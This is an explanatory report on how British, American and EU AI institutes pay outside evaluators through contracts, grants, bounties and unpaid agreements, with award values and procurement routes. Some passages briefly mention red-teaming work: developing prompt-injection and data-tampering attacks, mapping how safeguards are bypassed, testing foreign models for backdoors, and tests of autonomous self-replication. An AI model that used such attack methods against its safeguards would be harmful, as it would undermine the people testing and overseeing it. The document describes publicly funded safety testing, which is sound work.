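# How government AI institutes pay outside evaluators: contracts, grants and tenders in the UK, the US and the EU

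## Who tests AI models from outside, and why would a government pay them?

Companies that build AI models test them before release, and they often let outsiders test frontier models (the most capable general models at the time) as well. An external evaluator is an organisation that runs or builds such tests and is part of neither the developer nor the government. Three public bodies pay external evaluators: the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the UK, a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US, and the AI Office of the European Commission. Between them, they use contracts, grants and agreements under which the evaluator receives no money.

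Most of the work concerns severe harm. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause such harm, or help a person do it, such as breaking into a power company's network or growing a pathogen. In red-teaming, testers deliberately attack or misuse a system to find its weaknesses. An uplift study is an experiment in which some volunteers attempt a harmful task (or a safe stand-in for one) with a model's help, others attempt it without, and researchers compare how far each group gets. Practice in uplift studies is still unsettled, and NIST is taking comments on draft guidance for evaluating uplift until 22 February 2027. Officials call the weapons-related part of this work CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

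### The testers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It is best known for measuring the length of the tasks that AI agents (models that act through software tools) can finish on their own, where length is the time a skilled person would need. SecureBio is a nonprofit that specializes in preventing pandemics. Its biologists write tests of whether a model can help with the practical problems of a virology laboratory, which textbooks tend to leave out.

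Other testers work for profit. Irregular, which was called Pattern Labs until 2025, builds simulated computer networks to test how well models can hack. Others are large contractors, for which AI testing is a small part of the business. Battelle, a research organisation in Ohio, runs several of the US government's national laboratories under contract. Deloitte is an accounting and consulting firm that does a lot of public-sector work.

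These kinds of organisation overlap (Battelle is legally a nonprofit), and a government buyer probably cares less about legal form than about what each organisation has that the buyer lacks. SecureBio has people who know how virology experiments go wrong in the lab, while Battelle has the labs themselves. The large contractors also have long experience with government paperwork and staff who already hold security clearances. A nonprofit of a few dozen people may find the paperwork and clearances harder than the science.

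Besides government money, evaluators receive philanthropic donations, fees from the developers whose models they test and, in the case of firms like Irregular, investors' capital. METR has relied on donations and has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. Battelle and Deloitte earn nearly all their money from work unrelated to testing AI.

### The three institutes

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests frontier models with its own staff and funds research by others. It has no statutory power to make a developer hand over a model, so its access depends on the developers' consent.

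The American body has had three names in about three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change came from an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026, telling every federal department and agency to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence".

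NIST's page about the centre does not include the date the centre changed its name. NIST last edited its general page on AI, now headed *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order. The centre's new name appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance that NIST published jointly with two security agencies on 16 October. The centre therefore most likely changed its name in the two and a half weeks after the order.

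The name change is mostly a nuisance for anyone reading award records, because the technology is the same. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that existing contracts and grants are exempt, so older awards keep their old wording. Agencies have also applied the change inconsistently. Giella found both terms on the same State Department page, and NIST still lists a "CAISI Assessment" of a Chinese model under the CAISSI heading.

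NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's primary contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", an unusual duty for a testing body. Its agreements with developers and evaluators are voluntary, and none of its listed duties lets it compel anyone. The wider US approach is similar. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* records that an executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for working with developers.

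Unlike the other two institutions, the EU AI Office is a regulator. It is also the only one of the three that has kept its name. The Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the parts of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, that cover general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the Act lets the Commission evaluate these models, request information and corrective measures from their providers, and apply sanctions. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 92, the Commission may also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. The Office also promotes the development and use of AI in Europe, and several of its six units work mainly on that.

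*Looking ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compared the British and European bodies and noted two differences relevant to outside testing: the AI Office is a regulator, and AISI handles companies' proprietary information. It recommended that the two coordinate on some aspects of evaluation to avoid duplicating work, but stay separate where confidentiality requires it. These differences also affect testers under contract to either body. If a tester works for AISI, it may see information that a developer has shared voluntarily and could stop sharing. If it works for the AI Office, its findings may be used as evidence against a developer with a strong legal defence, so it presumably needs to document its work more thoroughly and improvise less.

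### Why not do it all in-house?

All three bodies employ technical people, so it is not obvious why they should buy tests from anyone.

Governments pay outside evaluators partly because their own institutes have too few people who can do the testing. The AI Office has more than 125 staff, but that number includes lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants, and AI safety is only one of its six units. Public pay scales make it hard to hire more testers, because engineers who can test a frontier model can usually earn several times as much building one. Some of the expertise is also so narrow that a permanent post would make little sense even if the money were available. An institute may need someone who has spent ten years growing a particular family of viruses, but only for a few weeks, to write questions and judge whether a model's answers would work.

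Developers also release models faster than governments recruit staff. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later. An institute that began advertising for a specialist when the June model came out would probably not have had one working by the time of the August release. An organisation that already has a working test can run it on a new model much sooner.

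This argument supports some ways of paying much better than others. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* gives a timetable for the Challenge Fund, the institute's programme of research grants. An applicant waits two to four weeks for a first answer, spends about two more on the full application, and then waits up to four for a decision. After both sides have signed, the project may take another two weeks to start. Even without the time it takes to sign, the process can take up to twelve weeks, which is longer than the gap between the two Chinese models. Grants may be a good way to get new methods, but they are a poor way to get next month's model tested unless the grant is already running.

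The need for laboratories, the first reason people give for using outside evaluators in biology, is a weaker reason than it looks because governments own laboratories. An uplift study with real cultures does need benches, safety approvals and instructors, which a team of software engineers in a government office lacks. But Britain has its defence science site at Porton Down, and NIST does biological research itself. CAISI's remit includes developing and conducting evaluations with the Department of Energy, which owns a network of national laboratories. An outside supplier's main advantage may be that it can bring volunteers into a laboratory at short notice without displacing other public work. In the US, the distinction between government and outside laboratories is blurred anyway, because Battelle runs some of the government's laboratories.

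An organisation that tests the newest agents needs some of the same precautions as the company that trained them. NIST and its partner agencies addressed their October guidance to organisations "training or evaluating highly capable SI agents", and its ten practices include technical controls, monitoring for unexpected activity, keeping evidence, and checking containment again before work resumes. Not many organisations can manage this, so a government that wants several such testers may have to help pay for them.

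Who chooses the tester also matters. In September 2026 the heads of the largest US AI companies signed a voluntary pact with President Trump, the Joint Commitment On Frontier Responsibilities, agreeing to work with external auditors. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the companies can apparently pick their own evaluators and need not publish what those evaluators find. Questions that no company wants to ask may therefore go unasked unless a government investigates them or funds someone else to. AISI applies similar reasoning to its grants, seeking proposals for research that would not happen without its money.

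An institute that pays outside evaluators still needs its own experts to decide which tests to buy and to judge whether the tests it receives are any good.

### One test, three arrangements

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a new model helps people with no laboratory training grow a harmless virus, as a stand-in for a dangerous one. The study needs a teaching laboratory, a hundred volunteers and several months. The institute might pay an outside tester that already has the laboratory.

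Under a **contract**, the institute chooses the question. Its staff write a specification that sets out which model to test, how many volunteers to use, what counts as success and when the report is due. The institute may then have testers compete for the work in a tender, or give it to one of them without competition, which is called a direct award. The chosen tester must deliver what the specification describes. If it notices halfway through that the volunteers plan well but cannot use a pipette, and would rather study that, the institute has to agree to the change. The institute normally pays on invoice after it has accepted the report or an agreed part of it. Who owns the data depends on the contract's clauses. The institute commonly takes either ownership of the results or a broad right to use them, since it commissioned the study to get them.

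Under a **grant**, the tester proposes a study and asks for money to carry it out. The institute publishes its priorities to set the boundaries and can reject the proposal. It can also influence the study's design. Shortlisted applicants to the Challenge Fund revise their full application with a "Research Sponsor" from AISI, so the funder may have shaped a fair amount of the virus study by the time it wins funding. AISI pays monthly in arrears, on condition that the tester reports progress against milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. The tester must therefore pay for the laboratory and volunteers first and recover the money later, which is harder for a young nonprofit than for a university. AISI does not state on its grants page who owns the results, but recipients of research grants usually keep them and give the funder a licence. Eligibility also differs from that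 for a contract. This fund is only for academic institutions and nonprofits, so SecureBio could propose the virus study but Deloitte could not.

Under an **unpaid agreement**, the two sides settle the question together, because either can walk away. The institute might provide early access to the model, computing time and its own scientists. The tester provides the laboratory and pays the volunteers from its own funds. The agreement divides the results, often letting each side keep what it made alone and both use what they made together. In the US, a common form is the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Federal law lets a government laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities to a CRADA but not pay its partner, although the partner may pay the laboratory. NIST reports that CAISI signed one with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for studying data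 without exposing it.

A tester might accept these terms because it values access to an unreleased model more than a fee, or because it hopes for paid work later. Unpaid agreements don't appear in spending records, so a tester can work closely with an institute for years without being listed among its suppliers.

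## How does the UK AI Security Institute pay outside testers?

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signs AISI's contracts and publishes them on two government websites, Contracts Finder and Find a Tender. Ten contracts for testing and related work, dating from January 2024 to December 2025, are worth about £14.4 million in total. AISI's grant programmes add up to more than twice that, but most of the grant money pays for research other than testing, and a substantial share comes from other funders. An outside tester is therefore more likely to be paid through a contract than a grant.

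### From direct awards to competitions

AISI bought its first tests without competition. In January 2024, a few months after the institute started, DSIT gave Pattern Labs (now Irregular) a direct award of £195,434 for cyber evaluation and advice on safeguards (DSIT, 2024). In April, DSIT moved the contract's end date to 25 April and raised its value to £293,151, an increase of exactly 50%. Procurement rules at the time generally let a buyer add up to that much to a contract for extra work without a new competition, so AISI seems to have used the full allowance. The public notice now contains both values in different fields, so a database may list either one.

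The other contract that January, for £235,084, went to FutureHouse, a San Francisco nonprofit that builds AI for scientific research. It was for biology tests in which the model can use software tools. DSIT (2024) justified the direct award by saying that only FutureHouse could supply the service "owing to technical reasons", an exception in procurement law, but did not explain the reasons. The claim is plausible because very few organisations had built such tests by then, but an outsider can't check it.

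By the summer AISI was holding competitions for contracts. Deloitte beat three other bidders for a £400,000 contract to build automated chemistry and biology benchmarks (fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark), according to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). For a similar purchase, DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* requires the supplier to write questions and marking schemes, find experts to answer the same questions for comparison, and have experts mark the answers. Another notice, DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*, also covers support for uplift studies and the calibration of automated graders, which means checking that a program marks answers much as an expert would. Stotles, a website that republishes tender notices, lists no value or supplier for either of these two purchases.

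Pattern Labs received a larger contract in September 2024. PublicTechnology reported its value as £500,000 in a headline and almost £460,000 in the article. The company was to develop new attacks on frontier models and defences against those attacks, and to run experiments on both. The attacks included prompt injection (slipping instructions into the text a model reads) and tampering with a model's training data. Pattern Labs also had to assemble sets of harmful requests that a model should refuse.

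Pattern Labs agreed the scope with AISI's researchers during the first month of the work. It then delivered code, data and reports continuously for five months and met AISI weekly for feedback. A contract like this is closer to hiring a team than to ordering a report. It gives the tester more say over the work than a textbook contract would, although AISI could still change direction every week.

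Faculty, a London AI company, won a related DSIT contract that autumn to map the safeguards of selected closed-source models and how attackers could get past them (DSIT, 2024). In the same month, DSIT hired the company Smarter Society to run a fund for buying tests from many small suppliers (DSIT, 2025).

The contracts became much larger in 2025. In July, DSIT gave Rethink Priorities UK a £5 million contract for research and evaluations on hacking and on models acting by themselves (*AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, DSIT, 2025). In August, it signed another £5 million contract with Prolific, an online platform that recruits study participants (DSIT, 2025). AISI wanted participants for about 20 uplift studies and 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on its users.

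Two smaller contracts were for advice about risk. DSIT (2025) hired SaferAI, a Paris nonprofit, to review AISI's risk assessment methods, again without competition. DSIT (2026) chose RAND Europe, a policy research organisation in Cambridge, to work out how the government could spot and monitor the risks of using advanced AI in critical national infrastructure.

| Date of award | Supplier | Work | Value | Route | Source |
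|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2024 | Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluation and advice on safeguards | £293,151 (at first £195,434) | Direct award | DSIT |
| 18 January 2024 | FutureHouse | Biology tests for models with software tools | £235,084 | Direct award | DSIT |
| 2 July 2024 | Deloitte | Chemistry and biology benchmarks | £400,000 | Call-off, 4 bidders | DSIT |
| 17 September 2024 (start of work) | Pattern Labs | New attacks on models, and protections | Almost £460,000 | Not reported | PublicTechnology |
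| 16 October 2024 | Faculty | Map of attacks and safeguards | £298,630 | Call-off, bidders not listed | DSIT |
| 21 October 2024 | Smarter Society | Running the Evaluation Sourcing Fund | £2,300,000 | Call-off, bidders not listed | DSIT |
| 1 July 2025 | Rethink Priorities UK | Research and evaluations, cyber and autonomy | £5,000,000 | Call-off, 18 bidders | DSIT |
| 21 August 2025 | Prolific | Participants and platform for human studies | £5,000,000 | Call-off, 2 bidders | DSIT |
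| 2 October 2025 | SaferAI | Review of AISI's risk assessment methods | £63,543 | Direct award | DSIT |
| 19 December 2025 | RAND Europe | Monitoring AI risks in infrastructure | £348,959 | Call-off, bidders not listed | DSIT |

Of the three largest contracts, which make up about 85% of the total, only the one with Rethink Priorities is for designing or running tests. The other two are with Prolific, which supplies test participants, and Smarter Society, which bought tests from others. The small specialists, FutureHouse and Pattern Labs, have contracts worth just under £1 million together.

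Many of the contracts are also short. Pattern Labs' first lasted twelve weeks, including its extension, and Faculty's lasted four and a half months. Faculty's and Smarter Society's contracts both ended on 31 March 2025, the last day of the government's financial year, which suggests that annual budgets determined their length at least as much as scientific needs did. Contracts as short as twelve weeks make it hard for a young organisation to hire permanent specialists such as biologists.

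METR and SecureBio are not among the nine suppliers, but AISI may still have had help from them. It publicly thanked METR for guidance on a programme for buying tests in late 2024. AISI has also mentioned funding Epoch AI, a research group, to interview AI researchers about the automation of their own work and how to test for it, but it did not give the amount or form of payment. The £14.4 million is best read as a minimum for what AISI has agreed to buy.

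### How a call-off works

Six of the ten contracts are call-offs from a dynamic purchasing system. DSIT identified the system in three of the six notices as RM6200, a list of AI suppliers set up by the Crown Commercial Service, which bought on behalf of the whole public sector. A call-off normally goes like this:

1. A supplier applies to join the list, which it can do at any time. The Crown Commercial Service checks such things as its legal status and finances, and the supplier states which services it offers.
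2. AISI writes a specification, and DSIT's buyers filter the list for suppliers that offer that kind of service.
3. DSIT invites those suppliers to bid. It doesn't have to advertise the contract publicly, because the public invitation was to join the list.
4. The suppliers send in written proposals and prices by a deadline.
5. Assessors score the bids, using weights that DSIT gave in the invitation.
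6. DSIT and the winner sign an order under the list's standard terms, and DSIT publishes an award notice.

Work can start soon after bidding closes. Smarter Society started after 12 days, RAND Europe after 31 days that included Christmas, and Faculty after eight weeks. These figures exclude the time spent writing the specification and waiting for bids, but a call-off probably still gets work started sooner than a grant from the Challenge Fund.

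The labels on the two websites make it hard to tell which contracts had competition. Find a Tender lists the Rethink Priorities contract as an award "without prior publication of a call for competition", although 18 suppliers bid for it, 13 of them small or medium-sized. Contracts Finder uses the same label for a competition among listed suppliers and a direct purchase from one of them. Its notices for Faculty, Smarter Society and RAND Europe don't state the number of bidders, but the rules for dynamic purchasing systems require a buyer to invite every supplier in the relevant category, so these three probably faced competition too.

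For the Rethink Priorities contract, DSIT gave 70% of the marks to quality, 20% to price and 10% to social value, which means wider public benefits such as training or local jobs. Central government policy set 10% as the minimum weight for social value. DSIT did not publish its price formula, but a common one gives full marks to the lowest bid and proportionally fewer to the others. Suppose one team bids £2 million and another bids £2.5 million. Under that formula, the first gets 20 points for price and the second gets 16. The second team could still win despite charging 25% more if it matched the first on social value and scored six marks more out of 100 for quality, which would be worth 4.2 points.

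Other notices, including those for Deloitte and Prolific, list price as the only criterion. A careless entry on the form is a more likely explanation than AISI buying the cheapest chemistry and biology benchmarks regardless of the quality of the questions. The FutureHouse notice also lists only price, although FutureHouse had no competitor, and the SaferAI notice gives technical quality and price a weight of 100% each.

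It is not clear who does the work under the Rethink Priorities contract. Rethink Priorities is better known for research on animal welfare and comparing charitable causes than for testing whether models can hack. It has also hosted other research teams and handled their administration, so the notice may name the legal recipient of the money but not the team that builds the tests. DSIT did not name any subcontractor.

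### What the contract values mean

None of these values is a record of what AISI has paid. DSIT first estimated the Rethink Priorities contract at £2.5 million and then listed it at £5 million, without giving a reason. The official notice for Faculty's contract gives a signed value of £298,630 but a range of up to £900,000. BidStats, a website that copies official notices, gives the same signed value in its copy of DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024), but puts the top of the range at £600,000. The official notice is the better source for the range.

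The Prolific contract shows that a listed value, here £5 million, might be far above the likely bill. DSIT expected the uplift studies to average 200 people for about four hours each, or 16,000 hours over 20 studies. Most of the other studies would have about 1,000 people, for 10 to 90 minutes. Forty of those at 90 minutes each would take 60,000 hours. For the combined 76,000 hours, £5 million works out at about £66 an hour, far more than people usually earn in online studies. AISI may want expensive participants, such as trained scientists, or a few very large studies (it allowed for up to 25,000 people in one). Otherwise, the £5 million is a ceiling that AISI doesn't expect to reach.

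### Buying many small tests through one company

A programmer with a good idea for a single test is unlikely to join a government supplier list, and running a procurement for £5,000 of work would cost more than the work was worth. AISI dealt with this by hiring Smarter Society to administer its Evaluation Sourcing Fund, under a contract that ran from 21 October 2024 to 31 March 2025. DSIT said the purpose was to buy external evaluations "to massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". It published the contract notice in October 2025.

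DSIT listed the contract at £2.3 million, within a range of up to £5.3 million. The £2.3 million probably included the money for tests, because it would be a very high price for five months of administration alone. But DSIT described the contract as being for "the administration of this evaluation fund", which could mean that it covered only Smarter Society's services and that the money for tests was separate. DSIT gave no split between the company's fee and payments to the people who built the tests, so the amount those people received is unknown.

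In the same months, the AI Security Institute (AISI) offered a bounty for tests of what models can do autonomously, such as copying themselves across the internet. A bounty is a reward for finished work that meets set criteria. AISI also wanted to buy or license agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and recover from errors. An applicant first sent in a design. If AISI liked it, the applicant received £2,000 for computing and built the test with AISI's feedback. AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful test. An applicant whose test failed kept only the computing money.

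AISI did not name the Evaluation Sourcing Fund in its call for the bounty, so the connection is an inference from the dates and the purpose. Work was due by 15 March 2025, two weeks before Smarter Society's contract ended. If the fund did pay for the bounty, and AISI accepted, for example, a hundred tests, their builders would have received between £500,000 and £1.7 million including computing, or about a fifth to three-quarters of the £2.3 million. Knowing how many tests AISI accepted would narrow this range.

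AISI also looked for a second go-between. DSIT's *AI Strategic Business Partner* describes a supplier that would help find and contract "a series of partners" to develop evaluations, and emphasises flexibility and speed. A website that republishes tenders lists the award with no supplier and a value of £0, which must be a placeholder.

Go-betweens probably let a government reach people it would otherwise never hire. But public records name only the go-between, so outsiders can't see who wrote the tests or whether those people also work for AI developers.

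### Grants for research on society's defences

AISI's first grant programme, Systemic AI Safety, pays for research on what may go wrong when hospitals, financial markets and energy grids come to depend on AI, and has little to do with testing models. Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* reports that technology secretary Michelle Donelan announced the programme at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, with up to £8.5 million in funding. AISI selected 20 projects, which were under way by mid-2025. In its call for the bounty, AISI described model evaluations as only one part of this field and kept its offer to people who build tests separate.

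Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, put the total at approximately £4 million. Twenty grants at the £200,000 limit would also total £4 million, so the figure may well have been calculated that way rather than by adding up the actual grants. If so, the real total is somewhat lower. AISI's grants page lists no total to check this against.

### The Challenge Fund

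The Challenge Fund looks like the best match for an evaluator that wants a grant, since AISI designed it partly to develop new evaluations. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported a budget of £5 million. Grants range from £50,000 to £200,000, so the budget could fund 25 to 100 projects. Its largest grant could give a nonprofit almost as much as FutureHouse got from its contract.

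The fund's results are hard to find. DSIT advertised the fund on 5 March 2025 (DSIT, 2025) and published a further notice on 3 July (DSIT, 2025). Both notices give a closing date of 1 August 2025 and a start date of 1 April 2026. DSIT last edited them in October 2025, and neither lists a recipient. Their status is "closed", which on Contracts Finder can mean the department is still considering applicants or found no suitable ones.

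AISI's guidance for a later programme, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), encouraged unsuccessful Challenge Fund applicants to apply to that programme, so AISI had rejected at least some applications by then. The official notices don't make clear whether the fund paid anyone, or whether any of those paid were evaluators.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is AISI's largest grant programme by far. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control, so most of it is about building safer models rather than testing existing ones.

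AISI launched the project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and partners had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in thirteen applications. Dividing £27 million by 60 gives an average of £450,000, more than twice the limit for a Challenge Fund grant. The funded projects come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

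Applicants began with a short expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then had about a month to develop it with a Research Sponsor, as in the Challenge Fund, but the sponsor had no vote on the final panel. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute, lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice, and whether the team can deliver. An application had to pass all five.

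Universities and nonprofits receive grants that cover all eligible costs. Like the Challenge Fund's grants, these are normally paid in arrears. Private funders may instead invest in companies in exchange for shares. Recipients own what they produce, and the funders settle any limits on publication case by case.

One condition may require the AI Security Institute to refuse an "enterprise" that has already received more than £315,000 of certain UK subsidies in three financial years. Universities and nonprofits are generally exempt, but the law defines an enterprise as an organisation that sells goods or services in a market, whether or not it makes a profit. A nonprofit might therefore count as an enterprise if it charges AI developers for evaluations, but not if it relies on donations.

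The example projects that AISI publicised are not closely related to testing. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system with one part that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying incentive theory to controlling AI systems. A Stanford group is trying to make the results of training more predictable. Other grants may include some testing, because alignment experiments usually need a way to measure whether a method has worked, but it would be wrong to count the £27 million as money for external evaluators.

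Bengio is also on the project's advisory board. AISI told applicants it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. It did not say what part, if any, the board plays in choosing projects.

### Who pays for the Alignment Project

Only part of the £27 million is British public money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Other funders include Microsoft, Anthropic, and Amazon Web Services, which provides computing. Schmidt Sciences and other philanthropic funders also contribute, as do two British research agencies and public bodies in Canada and Australia. The announcements contain no figures for the other companies or for AISI itself. The companies' combined share is at least a fifth and probably higher, but the funders haven't published enough to calculate it.

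OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the amount as $7.5 million and states that the company's money does not influence the selection process. This seems to contradict AISI's guidance, which let each funder score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI's account is more believable because the company joined after experts had reviewed the proposals, and it presented its grant as paying for more projects from a pool that had already passed. Who scored the applications may matter more for independence than who provided the money. Anthropic and Amazon were involved from the start and may have had more chance to use their own criteria, but whether they did is not public.

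In February 2026, AISI and the government both promised that a second round would open that summer, but it didn't. By August, AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, without giving a reason. AISI still expected to run further grants for academics. If the next programme is only for academics, an independent nonprofit evaluator could be worse off than under the Challenge Fund, which was open to both.

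### More money in 2026, but few new contracts

The RAND Europe contract started in January 2026. Later that year, DSIT (2026) gave Avella Security a short-term contract to continue providing security and programme support inside AISI. The contract doesn't cover testing. DSIT published a transparency notice for it on 16 June, six days before the award notice. Under the procurement law that took effect in February 2025, departments must generally publish such a notice before awarding a contract directly, so outsiders should be able to see future awards like the one to FutureHouse before DSIT signs them.

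DSIT also funds AI testing work outside AISI. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) records an award in January to set up a centre that will help develop new tools for testing AI, especially highly capable systems. The centre could become another source of work for evaluators, or a publicly funded competitor.

The largest change came in October 2026, when Andy Burnham's government set out its AI plans in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The plans include an additional £120 million for AISI, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and £100 million for a new national AI Biosecurity Lab.

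The £120 million is more than eight times the value of all ten contracts. It also has to cover AISI's own staff and computing, and the government has not announced a share for outside testers. AISI could use the money to hire the people contractors now supply. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources for the biosecurity lab, twice what the government is putting in.

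## How does the US government's AI testing centre pay outside testers?

The US centre appears to buy much less from outside testers than AISI does. In 2025, when the centre was called CAISI, NIST set up two paid arrangements for it, one for chemistry and biology tests and one for hacking tests. Together they let NIST spend up to about $5.1 million, and it had committed at least $1.15 million of that by about the end of the year. The centre also has unpaid partners.

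In American award records, the ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, and the obligation is what it has committed so far. Companies tend to announce the ceiling when they win an award, but they can only count on the obligation when hiring.

### The chemistry and biology agreements

On 14 August 2025, NIST signed basic ordering agreements with five organisations to develop tests of what frontier models can do in chemistry and biology. According to NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), the five are Battelle, Deloitte, SecureBio, Frontier Design Group (a company in Alexandria, Virginia) and Signature Science (a Texas scientific consulting firm that belongs to the Southwest Research Institute). The agreements have a ceiling of $3 million and initially run from 18 August 2025 to 17 August 2026. NIST can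 extend them by a year up to four times, to August 2030.

A basic ordering agreement sets the terms of future purchases but isn't itself a purchase. It lets NIST later write a short order instead of negotiating a whole contract. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, a page from a commercial tracker of federal awards, explains that agencies use these agreements when they don't yet know what they will need, how much of it, or at what price. That suits AI testing quite well, because in August 2025 CAISI could not have known which models would come out the following spring, or which of its existing tests would be too easy for them.

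If CAISI needs 200 new questions about a laboratory technique, NIST describes the work, agrees a price with one of the five organisations, and commits money when it signs the order. Until then, the organisation has an agreement but no income from it. It may have to keep biologists free for work that is never ordered, which Deloitte can do more easily than SecureBio.

Signature Science's announcement suggests that NIST can order from the company laboratory uplift studies and red-teaming by specialists in chemical and biological threats (Signature Science, 2025). The company has sold this kind of advice since 2023.

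NIST chose the five through an open competition, so nonprofits and companies of any size could bid. In late May 2025, it warned bidders that the work still lacked approvals required under President Trump's cost-cutting programme, the Department of Government Efficiency. Without those approvals, NIST could cancel the competition, and it would not reimburse anyone for preparing a bid. By then it had amended the bidding documents four times, and the fourth amendment changed the description of the work.

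Bids were due on 17 June. NIST signed the agreements two months later, and SecureBio's first order followed on 17 October. The four months from bid to order were longer than AISI's grant process, which takes up to twelve weeks before signature. Later orders should be quicker because the terms already exist, which is the main reason to set up such an agreement.

### One ceiling or five?

NIST did not say explicitly whether the five organisations share the $3 million ceiling or each have their own. If each has its own, NIST could spend up to $15 million in total.

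The ceiling is very probably shared. NIST announced all five agreements in a single notice and gave one "Total Agreement Ceiling Value" for them. It also used simplified purchasing procedures, which in 2025 generally covered purchases of up to $7.5 million, including any option years. A shared ceiling of $3 million fits comfortably under that limit and five separate ones would not. (This isn't conclusive, because the rules allowed up to $15 million for some purchases connected with defence against chemical or biological attack.)

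The evidence that each agreement has its own ceiling comes from how databases display them. Federal Compass lists $3 million for SecureBio's agreement, and the official notice lists the same amount for Battelle's. But trackers often copy a shared ceiling onto each supplier's record. For example, HigherGov's page for one company lists a $125 million ceiling for *NIST Cybersecurity And Privacy Support Services (CAPSS) IDIQ*, which is the limit for a whole group of contracts. Signature Science wrote only that NIST would issue orders "under a $3M ceiling", which could mean a separate ceiling or a shared one.

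If NIST split the whole $3 million evenly among five organisations over five years, each would get $120,000 a year, which might pay for one scientist.

### What SecureBio has received

SecureBio's record lists one order, for $331,800. Federal Compass divides this by the $3 million ceiling and reports that SecureBio's agreement is 11% used. With a shared ceiling, the order has used 11% of the money available to all five, and at most about $2.67 million remains for them. Calling the agreement a $3 million award to SecureBio would overstate the commitment about ninefold.

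In about May 2026, Sweetspot's *SECUREBIO INC*, a page from another tracker, still listed $331,800 and one award, so SecureBio had apparently gone about seven months without a second order. Neither tracker describes what SecureBio has to deliver for the money.

It is unclear whether NIST took up the first option year when the base period ended in August 2026. NIST has not announced an extension on the centre's news page, but it did not announce the original agreements there either, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence against an extension. Orders that NIST had already signed would normally remain in force after the ordering period ended. A dated entry in the federal spending records for an extension, or for a new order after 17 August, would show that NIST had taken up the option.

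### The cybersecurity order

NIST committed more money to tests of AI models' hacking abilities and used a very different route. HigherGov's *Development of Evaluation Tasks for Assessing Cybersecurity Capabilities of Frontier Models* records an order worth up to $2,095,338 to Analygence, a company in Maryland. The work was to run from 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026. About a quarter of the way through that period, NIST had obligated $813,700, or 39% of the maximum.

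NIST pays Analygence by the hour for this work, up to the limit. HigherGov estimates that the order would support an average of 13 full-time staff. Like AISI's contract with Pattern Labs for new attacks on models, it resembles hiring a team. Paying by the hour makes sense if CAISI expected to change which tasks it wanted, but it leaves NIST with more of the risk if the work goes slowly than a fixed price would, since a fixed-price supplier has to finish the agreed tests whatever they cost it.

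The order falls under a larger contract for cybersecurity and privacy support, which NIST awarded in November 2023 and which lasts until November 2028. NIST received 14 bids for the larger contract and gave places on it to more than one company. When it later wanted tests of AI models, it asked only those companies for offers, and got two. A company that specialised in testing AI could not compete for the order unless it had won a place almost two years earlier, before NIST had a working AI testing centre.

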